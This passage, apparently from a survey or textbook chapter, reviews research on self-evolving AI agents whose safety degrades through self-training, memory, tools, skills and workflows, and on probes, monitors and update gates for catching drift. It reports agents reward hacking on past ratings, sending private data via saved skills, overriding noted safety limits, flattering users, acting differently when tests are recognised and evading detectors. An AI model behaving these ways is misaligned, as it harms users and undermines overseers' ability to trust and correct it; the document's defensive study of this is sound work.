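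Swapping the partner may also show that what the assistant has learned can hurt its performance. If its directory lists "the invoice agent" as reliable with currencies, the assistant may trust a newcomer in that role without checking, and score below the fresh assistant's 50. The evaluator should therefore keep the new pair together for a while. If the evolved assistant reaches 62 with its new partner after ten sessions, and a fresh assistant needs forty, the evolved assistant has also become quicker at learning to work with new partners.

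## How values and behaviour degrade during self-improvement

An agent can get better at its tasks while getting worse in ways that its task score doesn't show. Suppose the finance assistant prepares 60 per cent of reports correctly in its early sessions and 80 per cent after a hundred sessions. It may have lost a skill, such as reading scanned invoices, but a test that includes scanned invoices would reveal the loss. Three other kinds of decline can leave the task score unchanged or even help raise it.

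The assistant may have dropped a habit, such as marking estimated figures, or its safety behaviour may have weakened, so that it sends payments without asking. Its goal may also have changed from writing accurate reports to writing reports that managers praise, which makes a difference only when there is bad news to report.

Each decline needs its own test. An evaluator can count how many estimates are labelled, and can plant payments that need approval to see whether the agent asks for it. To detect a changed goal, the evaluator needs cases where the old and new goals require different actions, such as a quarter when sales fell short of a manager's forecast.

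All three examples are value degradation because the assistant becomes less honest or less safe. A switch from tables to charts would only be drift. Misevolution is a narrower term for harmful change that results from an agent's own self-improvement, with no attacker involved.

### Four routes to misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term and looked for such changes in an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow. The table shows agents' failure rates on the tests, in per cent. A dash means there was no comparison.

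| Route | What counts as a failure | Before | After | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | Giving an unsafe answer | Below 37.3 | 40.5 | 37.3 |
| Memory | Carrying out a harmful coding request | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Memory | Repeating a harmful shortcut that had earned good ratings | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |
| Tools | Creating a tool and reusing it unsafely | – | 65.5 | – |
| Tools | Accepting outside code that hides an attack | – | 92.7 | 31.0 |
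| Workflow | Carrying out a harmful coding request | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

In self-training, a model writes its own exercises, attempts them and adjusts its weights according to the results. The figures in the table come from Absolute-Zero, in which one model alternates between setting coding problems and solving them. Safety fell in every Absolute-Zero model tested (7 or 14 billion parameters) and in a 70-billion-parameter model trained on planning tasks it had generated. Tests after every ten steps of a 200-step run showed a gradual decline. The exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety probably fell because the training rewarded only solving problems and did nothing to maintain the model's refusals. Some of the Absolute-Zero models started from versions not yet trained as assistants, so they had less safe behaviour to lose.

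Another system, SEAgent, learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks based on its recent failures. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided. The mitigation, a short round of safety training after the self-training, was tried on one Absolute-Zero model and recovered only about three points.

Memory can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. SE-Agent, a coding agent, spent three rounds repairing software and summarised the strategies that worked. With those strategies in its instructions, the model Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent. Shao and colleagues then told the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, which raised refusals to 66.9 per cent.

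The other memory test used 40 hand-written cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with past actions, their ratings and a new request. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user with a gunshot wound, because reassurance had earned good ratings. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking, where the agent exploits a shortcut associated with past success at the expense of the people it serves.

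In the tool tests, eight models each received 25 pairs of tasks. An agent might first write a tool for unpacking an archive and later have to unpack one that contained a malicious file path. On average, the tool was faulty in 34.5 per cent of cases. In another 31.0 per cent, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool and checking it again before reuse, but they did not test this.

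They also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the copies into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3 per cent of the time. Telling it to assess each project's safety raised that rate to 69.0 per cent. An agent that never learns might miss the same code just as often, so this result shows that self-improvement exposes agents to a danger, not that it makes their behaviour worse.

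The workflow test used AFlow, a method that searches for better sequences of steps. The initial workflow had a single step, which wrote an answer. After 20 rounds of optimisation on harmless programming problems, the workflow wrote three answers and chose one. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step favoured detailed answers. For example, it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only simulated doing so. Adding a reminder to consider safety when choosing had little effect.

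Choosing among three attempts could explain most of the fall in refusals. If each attempt has a 36.3 per cent chance of refusing and the final step always picks an answer over a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do. If the attempts are independent, that happens 4.8 per cent of the time (0.363³). Attempts at the same request are not independent, so this is only a rough check, but it shows how a workflow can become less safe while its base model refuses as often as before.

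### Contrived memories and ordinary ones

The hand-written cases use memories selected to show the harmful action earning good ratings, and a deployed agent might never collect such a misleading set. Shao and colleagues say that fixed memories gave them more control over the experiment, and that they saw similar results when agents built up memories in simulated conversations. In one simulation of 100 rounds, a customer-service agent stayed safe until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This suggests how one event can trigger a change, but there were only ten test queries at each point.

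Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, gave 40 cases of the same kind to 11 newer models. Some of the same researchers worked on both papers, so this is not an independent replication. Averaging the published results across models gives these percentages of unsafe responses:

| Domain | Without memory | With memory | With memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
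| Sales | 48.2 | 80.9 | 53.6 |
| Service | 0.9 | 89.1 | 80.0 |
| Medicine | 0 | 63.6 | 55.5 |
| Finance | 0.9 | 31.8 | 23.6 |

In the sales row, models responded unsafely in almost half of the control cases, which involved no memory, so memory accounts for about 33 points of the final 81% unsafe rate.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any condition, so bad memories don't always lead to bad behaviour. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0 to 100 per cent in service but stayed at 0 in finance. The warning cut its rate in sales from 100 per cent to 0 but made no difference in service. Two other models got worse in sales with the warning. Each domain had only ten cases, so a 10-point change represents one case.

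Liu and colleagues also repeated the tool tests and found that agents reused a tool unsafely in 24 to 56 per cent of cases, compared with a reported rate of zero before self-evolution. That rate is zero by definition, because an agent with no stored tools can't reuse one. A better control would measure how often a non-evolving agent writes unsafe code when it does the second task from scratch. In tests with outside code that contained a hidden attack, a safety reminder reduced Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate from 95.0 to 2.7 per cent but left Seed-OSS-36B's at about 89 per cent.

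*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best answer to the objection about contrived memories. Its agents collected memories only from harmless web tasks and household chores, and then received harmful requests. With a fixed set of memories, the share of harmful requests carried out rose by 1.8 to 14 percentage points across all 21 combinations of seven models and three benchmarks. These increases were far smaller than the largest effects of hand-written memories, but they occurred after the agents had learned only from ordinary tasks.

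Longer instructions can also affect a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. On BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37 per cent of requests at first, 51 per cent with memories from ReasoningBank, and 38 per cent with the extra instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17 to 22 per cent with memories and stayed at 17 per cent with the extra instructions. The increase therefore came from the content of the memories.

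Zhao and colleagues then read the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these memories explained how to do a task, such as opening a container and placing an object inside, but not when to stop. Retrieving more memories made the agents less safe, and safety was still declining in runs of more than 800 steps. When agents also stored experiences of refusing harmful tasks, they became safer but refused more legitimate requests. In the finance team, a memory of refusing to send salary data to a stranger could lead the assistant to refuse the payroll manager.

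### Unsafe steps inside useful skills

A skill specifies exactly what an agent should do, whereas a memory may only make it more likely to act. In an example from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save the script as the team's standard. Much later, somebody requests the standard scripts for a new copy of the project. The agent follows its saved skill and sends out the settings again, although this person didn't ask it to send anything.

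The experiment had 25 episodes of 21 tasks each. In each episode, three blocks of malicious tasks alternated with three blocks of related harmless tasks. The agent then began a new session, keeping only its skills, and attempted three more harmless tasks. The experiment covered 21 combinations of agent framework and skill-learning method, all with the base model MiniMax-M2.7.

Agents in all 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills. In 19 they retrieved one in the new session, and in 15 they caused harm there. With SkillOpt, agents in one framework wrote very general unsafe skills but never retrieved them. An evaluator who looked only at the agents' behaviour would miss those skills, and a later change to the retrieval system could lead agents to use them.

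Compared with agents that learned nothing, agents that learned skills completed more harmless work in 15 combinations and more malicious tasks in 17. If the finance team chose a method only by its score on useful work, it could easily choose one that also made the assistant better at doing harm.

Mao and colleagues call the problem skill misevolution, but an attacker wrote the malicious tasks, so it falls outside the narrower meaning of misevolution. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent. Zhao and colleagues found that harmless experience made agents more willing to carry out harmful requests. The two findings are compatible because Mao and colleagues tested whether agents would do harm when nobody asked for it, and that mostly required harmful experience.

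A little bad experience may be enough to make agents more harmful. In a further test with two of the combinations, a single block of three malicious tasks raised the harm rate from 16.0 to 35.3 per cent, and two more blocks raised it only to 41.3 per cent. The starting rate is surprisingly high for agents that had not yet been given any malicious tasks, which makes this result harder to interpret.

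A remedy called SafeEvolve checks skills when the agent writes them and again when it retrieves them. With two skill-learning methods on the OpenClaw framework, it reduced harm in the new session from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, down from 53.3 to 40.7 per cent. With a gentler version, harm was 5.3 per cent and completion 52.0 per cent. With SecureClaw, an existing security add-on based on fixed rules, harm was 4.7 per cent and completion 60.0 per cent. These rates imply six harmful outcomes in 150 tasks for SafeEvolve and seven for SecureClaw, so SafeEvolve has no clear advantage.

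### Tracing a failure to an update

An evolved agent can also fail by chance, or because the base model would have failed anyway. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) criticise Shao and colleagues for comparing overall failure rates without establishing which failures came from self-evolution. *SEABENCH* gives the same tests to each evolving agent and a non-evolving partner.

The agents assist a fictional user and can access her email, calendar, finances and health records. Each of the 48 task sequences has five ordinary tasks, during which the agent may update itself, followed by five safety tests with updates switched off. Depending on the sequence, the agent can change its standing instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills. The agent can complete every safety test without doing anything unsafe.

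In one sequence, an agent running Grok 4.3 wrote itself a permanent instruction to include full membership numbers in all its work on insurance and benefits. The user later asked for a message telling a friend that she might be late for dinner, and specifically asked for membership numbers and banking details. The evolved agent included her insurance numbers, bank balance and recent transactions in the message, while the non-evolving agent responded safely. The new instruction seems to have caused the difference, but one could argue that the evolved agent was doing what the user asked.

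Across three models, evolved agents completed 47.2 per cent of the tasks in the safety tests, compared with 35.7 per cent for their partners. But they failed on safety in 316 of the 720 tests (43.9 per cent), while their partners failed in none.

The non-evolving agent's zero failure rate exaggerates its contrast with the evolved agent because of how the tests were chosen. Das and colleagues revised each test up to five times to find a version on which the evolved agent failed, the non-evolving agent stayed safe, and a language model could link the failure to an earlier update. They acknowledge that the resulting cases may not be representative, but argue that even one unsafe path shows a problem that needs attention.

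Counting every version of the tests, including the rejected ones, gives a fairer comparison. Evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2 per cent), and non-evolving agents failed 833 (24.3 per cent). The 7.9-point difference is probably still too large, because the search favoured tests that would separate the two agents. Das and colleagues report an extremely small probability of seeing such a difference by chance, but their calculation treats revisions of the same test as independent evidence.

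Agents failed most often when they could change their tools and skills. They failed 55.8 per cent of the selected tests in that case, compared with 38.8 per cent when they could change their standing instructions and 37.1 per cent when they could change their memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only if the caller asked it to.

Das and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparison links a failure to self-evolution as a whole, not to a particular update. To trace a failure to one rule, an evaluator would need to compare two agents that differ only in that rule. The finance team could do this by deleting a single suspicious note from a copy of its assistant and repeating the test several times.

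### Rewards that could favour flattery

An agent that learns from its users' reactions may learn to please them. Synergy is open to this risk because it infers rewards from the few messages that follow a task. Suppose a manager has predicted that sales will grow, but they fall. One report praises the forecast and mentions the fall in a footnote, and the manager replies, "Great, thanks!" Another opens with the fall, and the manager questions the figures. The first report may earn the better reward. If the manager discovers the problem at the end of the quarter and regrets relying on that report, Synergy will already have updated the value of the memories behind both.

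With repeated use, the value of a memory in Synergy moves towards the average reward it receives. If memories of softening bad news receive a reward of 1 in eight cases out of ten and 0 in the other two, their value will approach 0.8. If memories of plain reporting receive 1 in five cases, 0 in three and −1 in two, their value will approach 0.3. Synergy would then tend to retrieve the memories of softening bad news when it writes the next report.

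Researchers have shown some steps of this process, but not the whole chain.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Users reward flattery or needless concessions | Plausible, but the experiments used simulated users or invented ratings |
| The system turns a good reaction into a higher value for the memory | Part of Synergy's design |
| The agent repeats a highly rated action where it does harm | Shown by Shao and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, mostly with hand-written memories |
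| Training on users' preferences makes a model less honest | Shown by Liu and colleagues with simulated users |
| Everyday reactions make a deployed agent more flattering over months | Conjecture |

In the training experiment, Liu and colleagues had models talk to simulated users, some of whom had biased preferences, and trained four models on the conversations the users liked. Models trained on conversations that biased users liked were more likely to contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure than models trained on those that ordinary users liked. The difference was larger when models imitated the chosen conversations than when they trained with KTO, which learns directly from preferences. This experiment changed the models' weights, so it doesn't show that a memory system such as Synergy's would have the same effect.

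Needless concessions could arise in the same way. The customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation learned to associate refunds with high ratings. An assistant in the finance team might similarly approve late expense claims because employees thank it for doing so.

### Changed behaviour and changed goals

A fall in refusals doesn't necessarily mean that an agent's values have changed, since the agent may have become more capable of doing harm without becoming more willing. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, some agents had at first failed to carry out harmful requests because they got the output format wrong. On the household tasks, memories that corrected the format caused between 18 and 39 per cent of the changes from safe to unsafe behaviour, depending on the model.

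An agent can also fail to carry out a harmful request without refusing it. After SE-Agent's evolution, 54.4 per cent of harmful requests led to a refusal, 20.6 per cent to a successful attack, and the other 25 per cent to neither. An evaluator should therefore report refusals, failed attempts and successful attacks separately. The finance team would care about any increase in harm, but the remedy would depend on whether the assistant had become more willing to comply with harmful requests or only better at carrying them out.

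An agent's written reasoning offers some further evidence about its priorities. Das and colleagues examined 480 reasoning records from Kimi K2.5. In 39.2 per cent of records from evolved agents, the agent noted a safety limit and then overrode it, compared with 20.8 per cent for non-evolving agents. Overriding a limit after noticing it seems closer to a change of priorities than never noticing it. The difference was smaller for GPT 5.6 Luna, at 16.2 against 11.3 per cent, although the researchers had only summaries of its reasoning. The search for failures also shaped the tests, so both differences may be larger than in ordinary use.

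Even the agents that chased good ratings may not have acquired a new goal. An agent that keeps offering refunds could be pursuing high ratings or copying its past behaviour. To tell the two apart, an evaluator could give it an unfamiliar way to earn a high rating, such as hiding a delivery delay. An agent that pursued ratings would also hide the delay, while one that only copied would just keep offering refunds. The experiments tracked unsafe actions, and none included such a test, so they are better evidence of harmful habits than of goal drift. Even the longest covered only hundreds of steps.

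Other agents may also influence what an agent values. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each agent had a file of core instructions that it could rewrite. Agents with weaker models read posts but didn't change their files much, while those running MiniMax-M2.1 made many changes. Agents whose original instructions put security first mostly kept those instructions.

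The researchers gave four models one file that MiniMax-M2.1 had rewritten, then tested them on 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. The share of successful attacks fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent for Qwen3-32B and by 3 to 10 percentage points for the other three. Two of the models improved on only one page.

The network's content may explain why the file made the models safer. Of the 100 most popular posts, 34 discussed safety, and Liu and colleagues suspect that people heavily influenced what appeared there. If the content did matter, a group that praised speed and mocked caution might make its members less safe, but Liu and colleagues did not test that. They also measured resistance to attack, not whether the agents came to share norms. To study norms, an evaluator could place identical assistants in groups with different customs, such as always or never asking before a payment,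 and then test each assistant alone.

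## Detecting drift and deciding which updates to keep

The finance assistant could stop asking before it sends payments without any change in its task score. To catch such a change and undo it, the team can follow five steps:

1. Write down what must not change.
2. Turn each item on the list into behaviour probes, which are fixed test cases that show whether it still holds.
3. Run the probes on every checkpoint and on the non-evolving baseline, here a saved copy of the assistant from before session 1.
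4. If the two behave differently, switch off the assistant's learned state to see whether it is the cause.
5. Accept, repair or roll back the update.

### Probes for behaviour that should stay the same

"Be honest" is too vague to test. The list could instead include "asks before any payment over £100" and "labels every estimate". Each item needs several probes, including some that put the assistant under pressure, such as an urgent request from a manager to pay a supplier. The probes should also include cases where the assistant shouldn't ask, to catch needless questions.

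*ContextEcho* (2026) tested whether 23 models' answers to questions about themselves changed during long coding sessions. Every model got the same 25 probe questions with the same introduction. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 without being told when in the session it came, and the researchers checked these scores against another judge and a measure that needs no judge. For 22 of the 23 models, answers changed more on the five questions closest to the coding work than on the full set. These changes occurred within a session, so they are not evidence of lasting drift, but they are a good reason to write probes that resemble the assistant's real work.

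Some variation in a model's answers is normal even when the model hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which the same version of a model gave a different answer 2.8 or 7.0 per cent of the time when asked again. Because of such variation, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends repeated runs with the model, tools and starting memory held fixed. The finance team could run the baseline on all the probes twice before session 1, and treat a later change as drift only if it is clearly larger than the difference between those two runs.

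### How many trials the team needs

If the assistant passes all of its 100 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, because at that rate it would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all (0.97¹⁰⁰). In general, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

Detecting a small rise takes many more trials. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from rate p₁ to rate p₂, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, each version needs about this many:

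n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| What the team wants to find out | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Whether the failure rate is below 1% | 300 without a failure |
| Whether the failure rate is below 0.1% | 3,000 without a failure |
| Whether the rate has risen from 1% to 10% | 100 for each version |
| Whether the rate has risen from 1% to 5% | 280 for each version |
| Whether the rate has risen from 1% to 2% | 2,300 for each version |

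Few teams have the resources to run 2,300 trials for every item at every checkpoint. The finance team could run 100 per item each time, which would catch a large change, and save the bigger test for higher-stakes decisions, such as whether to let the assistant pay suppliers directly. The trials should also cover many situations, because running 23 probes 100 times each measures behaviour in those 23 situations precisely but reveals little about others.

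More tests also produce more false alarms. With 20 items on the list, at least one false alarm is likely at any checkpoint, so the team should repeat a failed test with new trials before changing anything.

### Tracing a change to its cause

If the assistant passed the payment probes before session 1 but fails them after session 60, the team runs the same probes on the baseline and on the assistant with its learned state turned off.

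| Learned state off | Baseline | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Something in the learned state |
| Fails | Passes | A change that the switch left in place, such as new weights or an edited script |
| Fails | Fails | A change in the base model, the tools or the scoring |

The last row is the reason to rerun the baseline each time instead of relying on old results. A provider can change the model behind a name without telling its customers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

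If the learned state is causing the failure, the team can switch off half of the notes, check whether the failure remains, and repeat with whichever half contains the cause. If one note out of 64 is responsible, this takes six rounds. The search can fail when two notes cause the problem together, and *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) warns that skills that pass their tests separately may still conflict. Its gate therefore tests each skill alone and then in combination with others.

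### Small losses that add up

A team that compares each version only with the one before can accept a large decline over many updates. Suppose an assistant asks for approval on 99 per cent of payments, and the team allows each update to lower that share by up to one percentage point, since a difference that small is usually noise. After 20 updates, the share could have fallen to 79 per cent, even though every update met the rule.

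Medical researchers call the same problem biocreep. It arises when researchers only have to show that each new drug is not much worse than the last. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates it with four successive treatments that are 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent less effective than the original. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing the permitted loss of effectiveness partly on the original drug's placebo-controlled trials.

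For an agent, the equivalent is to compare each new version with the baseline and limit the total loss since session 1. The team still needs to compare it with the previous version, because an assistant that has gained 15 points on invoices could lose 10 of them and still beat the baseline. This second comparison also helps identify which update caused a loss.

### Deciding whether to save an update

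Checkpoints reveal a harmful change only after the agent has saved it. An update gate tests each change first. The usual gate accepts any change that raises the score on a fixed set of validation tasks. If the agent proposes hundreds of changes, some will raise the score by luck.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often the usual gate accepts edits that don't help. A separate language model proposed edits to the prompts of small Qwen2.5 models, and the gate used the same 40 problems every round. Another 120 problems served as an independent check. When no real improvement was available, the gate still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. On the independent problems, 72 to 100 per cent of these edits brought no gain, and the weakest model's score fell by 4.9 points.

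The PACE gate runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores any problem that both solve or both fail. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds, and halves it whenever only the old version does. It accepts the change if the score reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the score stays at or below 1 on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

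Eight wins in a row are enough (1.5⁸ = 25.6), but with one loss the new version needs ten wins, so the gate is slow to accept small improvements. If the finance team has 40 test reports and uses each once, a change that breaks none of them has to fix at least eight, a gain of 20 points. In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a bad instruction whose removal was worth about 18 points, and agents with the gate gained 14 points on average. The 1-in-20 limit also applies to each proposal separately, so up to ten of 200 worthless proposals could be expected to pass. The experiments had only three to five runs per setting and don't show how the gate would work for larger agents.

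An average can also hide broken skills. Suppose one proposed note fixes 8 reports and breaks none, while another fixes 28 and breaks 20. Both raise the number of correct reports by 8. If the notes made no real difference, a result at least as good would occur 0.4 per cent of the time for the first and about 16 per cent of the time for the second.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built a gate that separates such cases. With w as the number of tasks that a change fixes and ℓ as the number it breaks, the gate requires:

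w − λℓ > 0

The weight λ is the number of fixes needed to offset one break. With λ = 2, the first note scores 8 and the second scores −12. The gate also requires a statistically reliable gain and limits the share of solved tasks that a change may break.

Wang and colleagues compared this gate with the usual one on five benchmarks and four models, using SkillOpt to propose edits for both. In 19 of 20 settings, the edits their gate accepted broke a smaller share of solved tasks, and final scores were 8.73 points higher on average. But the tables omit scores from before learning, so readers can't tell how much of that difference came from useful edits and how much from avoiding bad ones. The gate also reuses its validation tasks, so its error rate over a whole run isn't controlled, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

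### The price of caution

A stricter gate also rejects good changes. Lin and colleagues measured both kinds of error in EvoPathBench by testing every candidate update, including the rejected ones, on market episodes that the gate never used.

| Result (per cent) | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| Improvements missed | 0 | 16.5 |
| Accepted updates that improved held-out scores | 9.3 | 29.5 |
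| Potential gain captured | 69.0 | 47.2 |
| Agreement between validation and held-out results | 56.9 | 55.8 |

The safeguards halved the harmful updates, but validation predicted held-out results no better than before. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent became more stable mainly because it accepted fewer updates. The share of accepted updates that helped more than tripled, so the gate was not rejecting at random. About seven in ten accepted updates still brought no improvement on held-out tasks.

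With safeguards, the agent accepted fewer updates, but its gain over the baseline rose by 0.368 on familiar probes and 1.420 on changed ones, and it forgot less. This fits the results from SAGE, whose gate rejects every edit the usual gate would and can reject more. When the agent generated four candidates instead of one, the best candidate was better, but the agent's gain on changed probes fell by 1.463.

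A gate can also keep a rule that the agent should drop. In one of the reversed-rule streams, a proposed skill raised the score on the new kind of task by 12.1 and lowered the average on earlier tasks by 2.9. SkillBoost rejected it because it made one of the four validation tasks worse. A gate that chose the highest average would have had a worse result, because it would have accepted another skill that lowered the new task's score by 8.9. If the finance team starts including refunds in its reports, it has to correct the old test reports too, or the gate will keep rejecting updates that follow the new policy.

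Some gates check an update's text without running it. In *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026), a language model compares the old and new text of a skill and rejects the edit if useful rules have gone missing. This takes little compute and can catch a deleted rule, but it depends on the model's judgment of what the text will do. *DoppelVet* (2026) instead tests whether the checker could tell a good update from a bad one, by searching for a second update that looks identical to the checker but might behave differently. For example, two notes could produce the same correct table, although one of them tells the assistant to skip approval. A checker that sees only the table could not distinguish them, so passing its check would be weak evidence that an update is good.

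### Repairing an update or rolling it back

*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) adds the option of refining an update instead of accepting or rejecting it. It argues that a higher score on the target task is a poor reason to save a lesson, because many apparently useful lessons contain unsafe shortcuts or apply too broadly. For example, "pay repeat suppliers without asking" might become "pay repeat suppliers without asking if the amount is under £100 and the bank details haven't changed". The refined lesson has to pass the probes again, because the new conditions may be wrong too.

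If the team can't find or repair the bad update, it can restore the last checkpoint that passed and add the later updates back one at a time. Deleting a single note may not be enough, because the assistant may have copied the rule into a script or used it to write other notes. Restoring a checkpoint also can't recall a payment, so irreversible actions need approval beforehand, regardless of the probe results.

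### SAHOO's three checks

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, combine drift detection, rules and a forecast of decline in one system. Its drift measure, the Goal Drift Index, compares an agent's current answer with its original one:

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The meaning part is the distance between numerical representations of the two answers, and the distribution part compares recent answers as a group with the original ones. The system stops when drift passes 0.44, a limit set with the help of human labels.

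This index measures how much the text has changed, which can be very different from how much the agent's goals have changed. Suppose the finance assistant replaces its tables with short paragraphs, and the four parts, in the order of the formula, are 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.6. Drift is 0.47, which is high enough to stop the system, although the change of format is harmless. If the assistant instead drops the word "estimated" from one figure, the parts might be 0.02, 0.02, 0 and 0.05. Drift is about 0.02, although the report has become less honest.

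The second check is the share of explicit rules that an answer satisfies, such as a rule against invented facts. When an answer breaks a rule, the system asks the model to fix it in the next prompt, but it stops automatically only if the share falls to zero. An assistant that followed nine of ten rules but broke the one about payments would score 0.9 and keep running. The third check fits a line to past quality scores and estimates the chance that the next score will fall well below the best so far.

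Sahoo and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3-8B on 189 programming, mathematics and truthfulness tasks. The model revised its answer to each task for up to 20 rounds. Quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 on programming, from 0.689 to 0.805 on mathematics and from 0.678 to 0.704 on truthfulness. Average drift stayed below the limit, and all 170 rule violations occurred on truthfulness tasks.

These gains come from retrying, since nothing the model learned on one task carried over to the next. Sahoo and colleagues also didn't test the system without the safeguards. They say it would probably drift more, but the experiment can't show whether the safeguards made any difference. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer, with 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another.

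The paper's mathematical bounds on drift depend on assumptions that a deployed agent is unlikely to meet. The main one is that drift in each round can't exceed a fixed multiple of the change in quality, so if quality stays the same, drift must be zero. But an assistant that stops asking before it makes payments may produce the same reports as before, so the assumption excludes the case the finance team is worried about. The bounds also require changes in quality to be independent from round to round, whereas one bad note can affect every later session.

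One of the bounds also contains an error. It implies that drift grows only with the square root of the number of rounds when quality has no overall trend. But the bound adds up the sizes of the changes, so rises and falls in quality don't cancel out, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If changes average zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, their sizes add up to about 160 points after 100 rounds, not 20.

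Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that if the original agent was already unsafe, the index measures distance from an unsafe starting point, and that an agent designed to evade the detector might succeed. They recommend saving a checkpoint every round and having people review the logs every 10 to 20 rounds, which doesn't depend on the bounds.

### Changes that probes can miss

Probes stop working if they leak into the agent's memory. Even when the test copy can't save anything, the agent may find old probes in a shared folder or an email about the results. The team can keep some probes sealed and use each only once. The agent has probably learned the familiar probes if it does much better on them than on equally difficult sealed ones.

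The judge can also change, because a provider may update the model that grades the answers. If the judge is the same model as the agent, it may also have the same blind spots. In SEABENCH, Kimi K2.5 was both the judge and one of the three models under test. The finance team could save 200 answers that people have graded and have the judge grade them at each checkpoint. If the judge's grades change between checkpoints, it has drifted.

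An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *ContextEcho* introduced each question by telling the model to set its coding task aside, which made the questions easy to distinguish from ordinary work. Hiding probes among normal requests helps. If the agent recognises the probes, running more of them, even 2,300, only gives a more precise measure of how it behaves in tests.

Checking real work avoids this problem. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before its answer goes out. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. The monitor caught about 90 per cent of failures caused by changed instructions or memory but only 54.8 per cent of those caused by changed tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool. Harmful outputs made up 41 per cent of this test. If they made up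 1 per cent of the finance assistant's work, only about 7 per cent of the monitor's warnings would be correct at the same error rates.

Finally, users may want some of the changes that probes detect. If the finance director raises the approval limit from £100 to £500, the assistant should start to fail the old probe for a £300 payment. Somebody with authority over payments should then amend the list, record the reason and write new probes for that item. The other items keep their original baseline. Neither the assistant nor a manager who just wants fewer questions should be able to amend the list.

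## Measuring improvement in deployed agents

When the finance assistant goes into daily use, its team loses most of the conditions that made a controlled test possible. Requests seldom repeat exactly. There may be nobody who knows the right answer when a report goes out, and an error may surface only during an audit. As users come to trust the assistant, they give it harder work, so its success rate can stay flat while its skill grows. Clearer requests and new base models can also raise the rate.

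A rise in the success rate over six months therefore mixes the effect of experience with the effects of these other changes. To isolate the effect of experience, the team needs a control that runs alongside the assistant in real use.

### Sending some requests to a twin without memory

The control is a copy of the assistant that keeps no learned state, like the non-evolving baseline in a benchmark. The developer randomly assigns it a fixed share of the suitable requests, such as one in five. A request is suitable if somebody can check the result and easily redo the work, which rules out payments. The developer applies any change in the model or tools to both versions on the same day.

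Each request goes to one of the two copies at random, so both get the same mix of easy and hard work from the same users. Suppose the assistant completes 70 per cent of requests in the first month and 82 per cent in the sixth, while the twin goes from 70 to 78 per cent. The team can credit about 4 points of the assistant's 12-point gain to what it learned. The other 8 would have come anyway, perhaps from a better model or clearer requests.

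That 4-point gap could be due to chance. At ten requests a day, the sixth month has about 210 requests, and the twin gets 42 of them, so chance alone gives the difference between the two success rates a standard deviation of about 7 points. Reducing that standard deviation to 2 points would take about 520 requests for the twin and 2,080 for the assistant, which is roughly a year's work. If the gap stayed at 4 points during that time, using the twin as a control would mean about 21 failed requests that the assistant would have completed.

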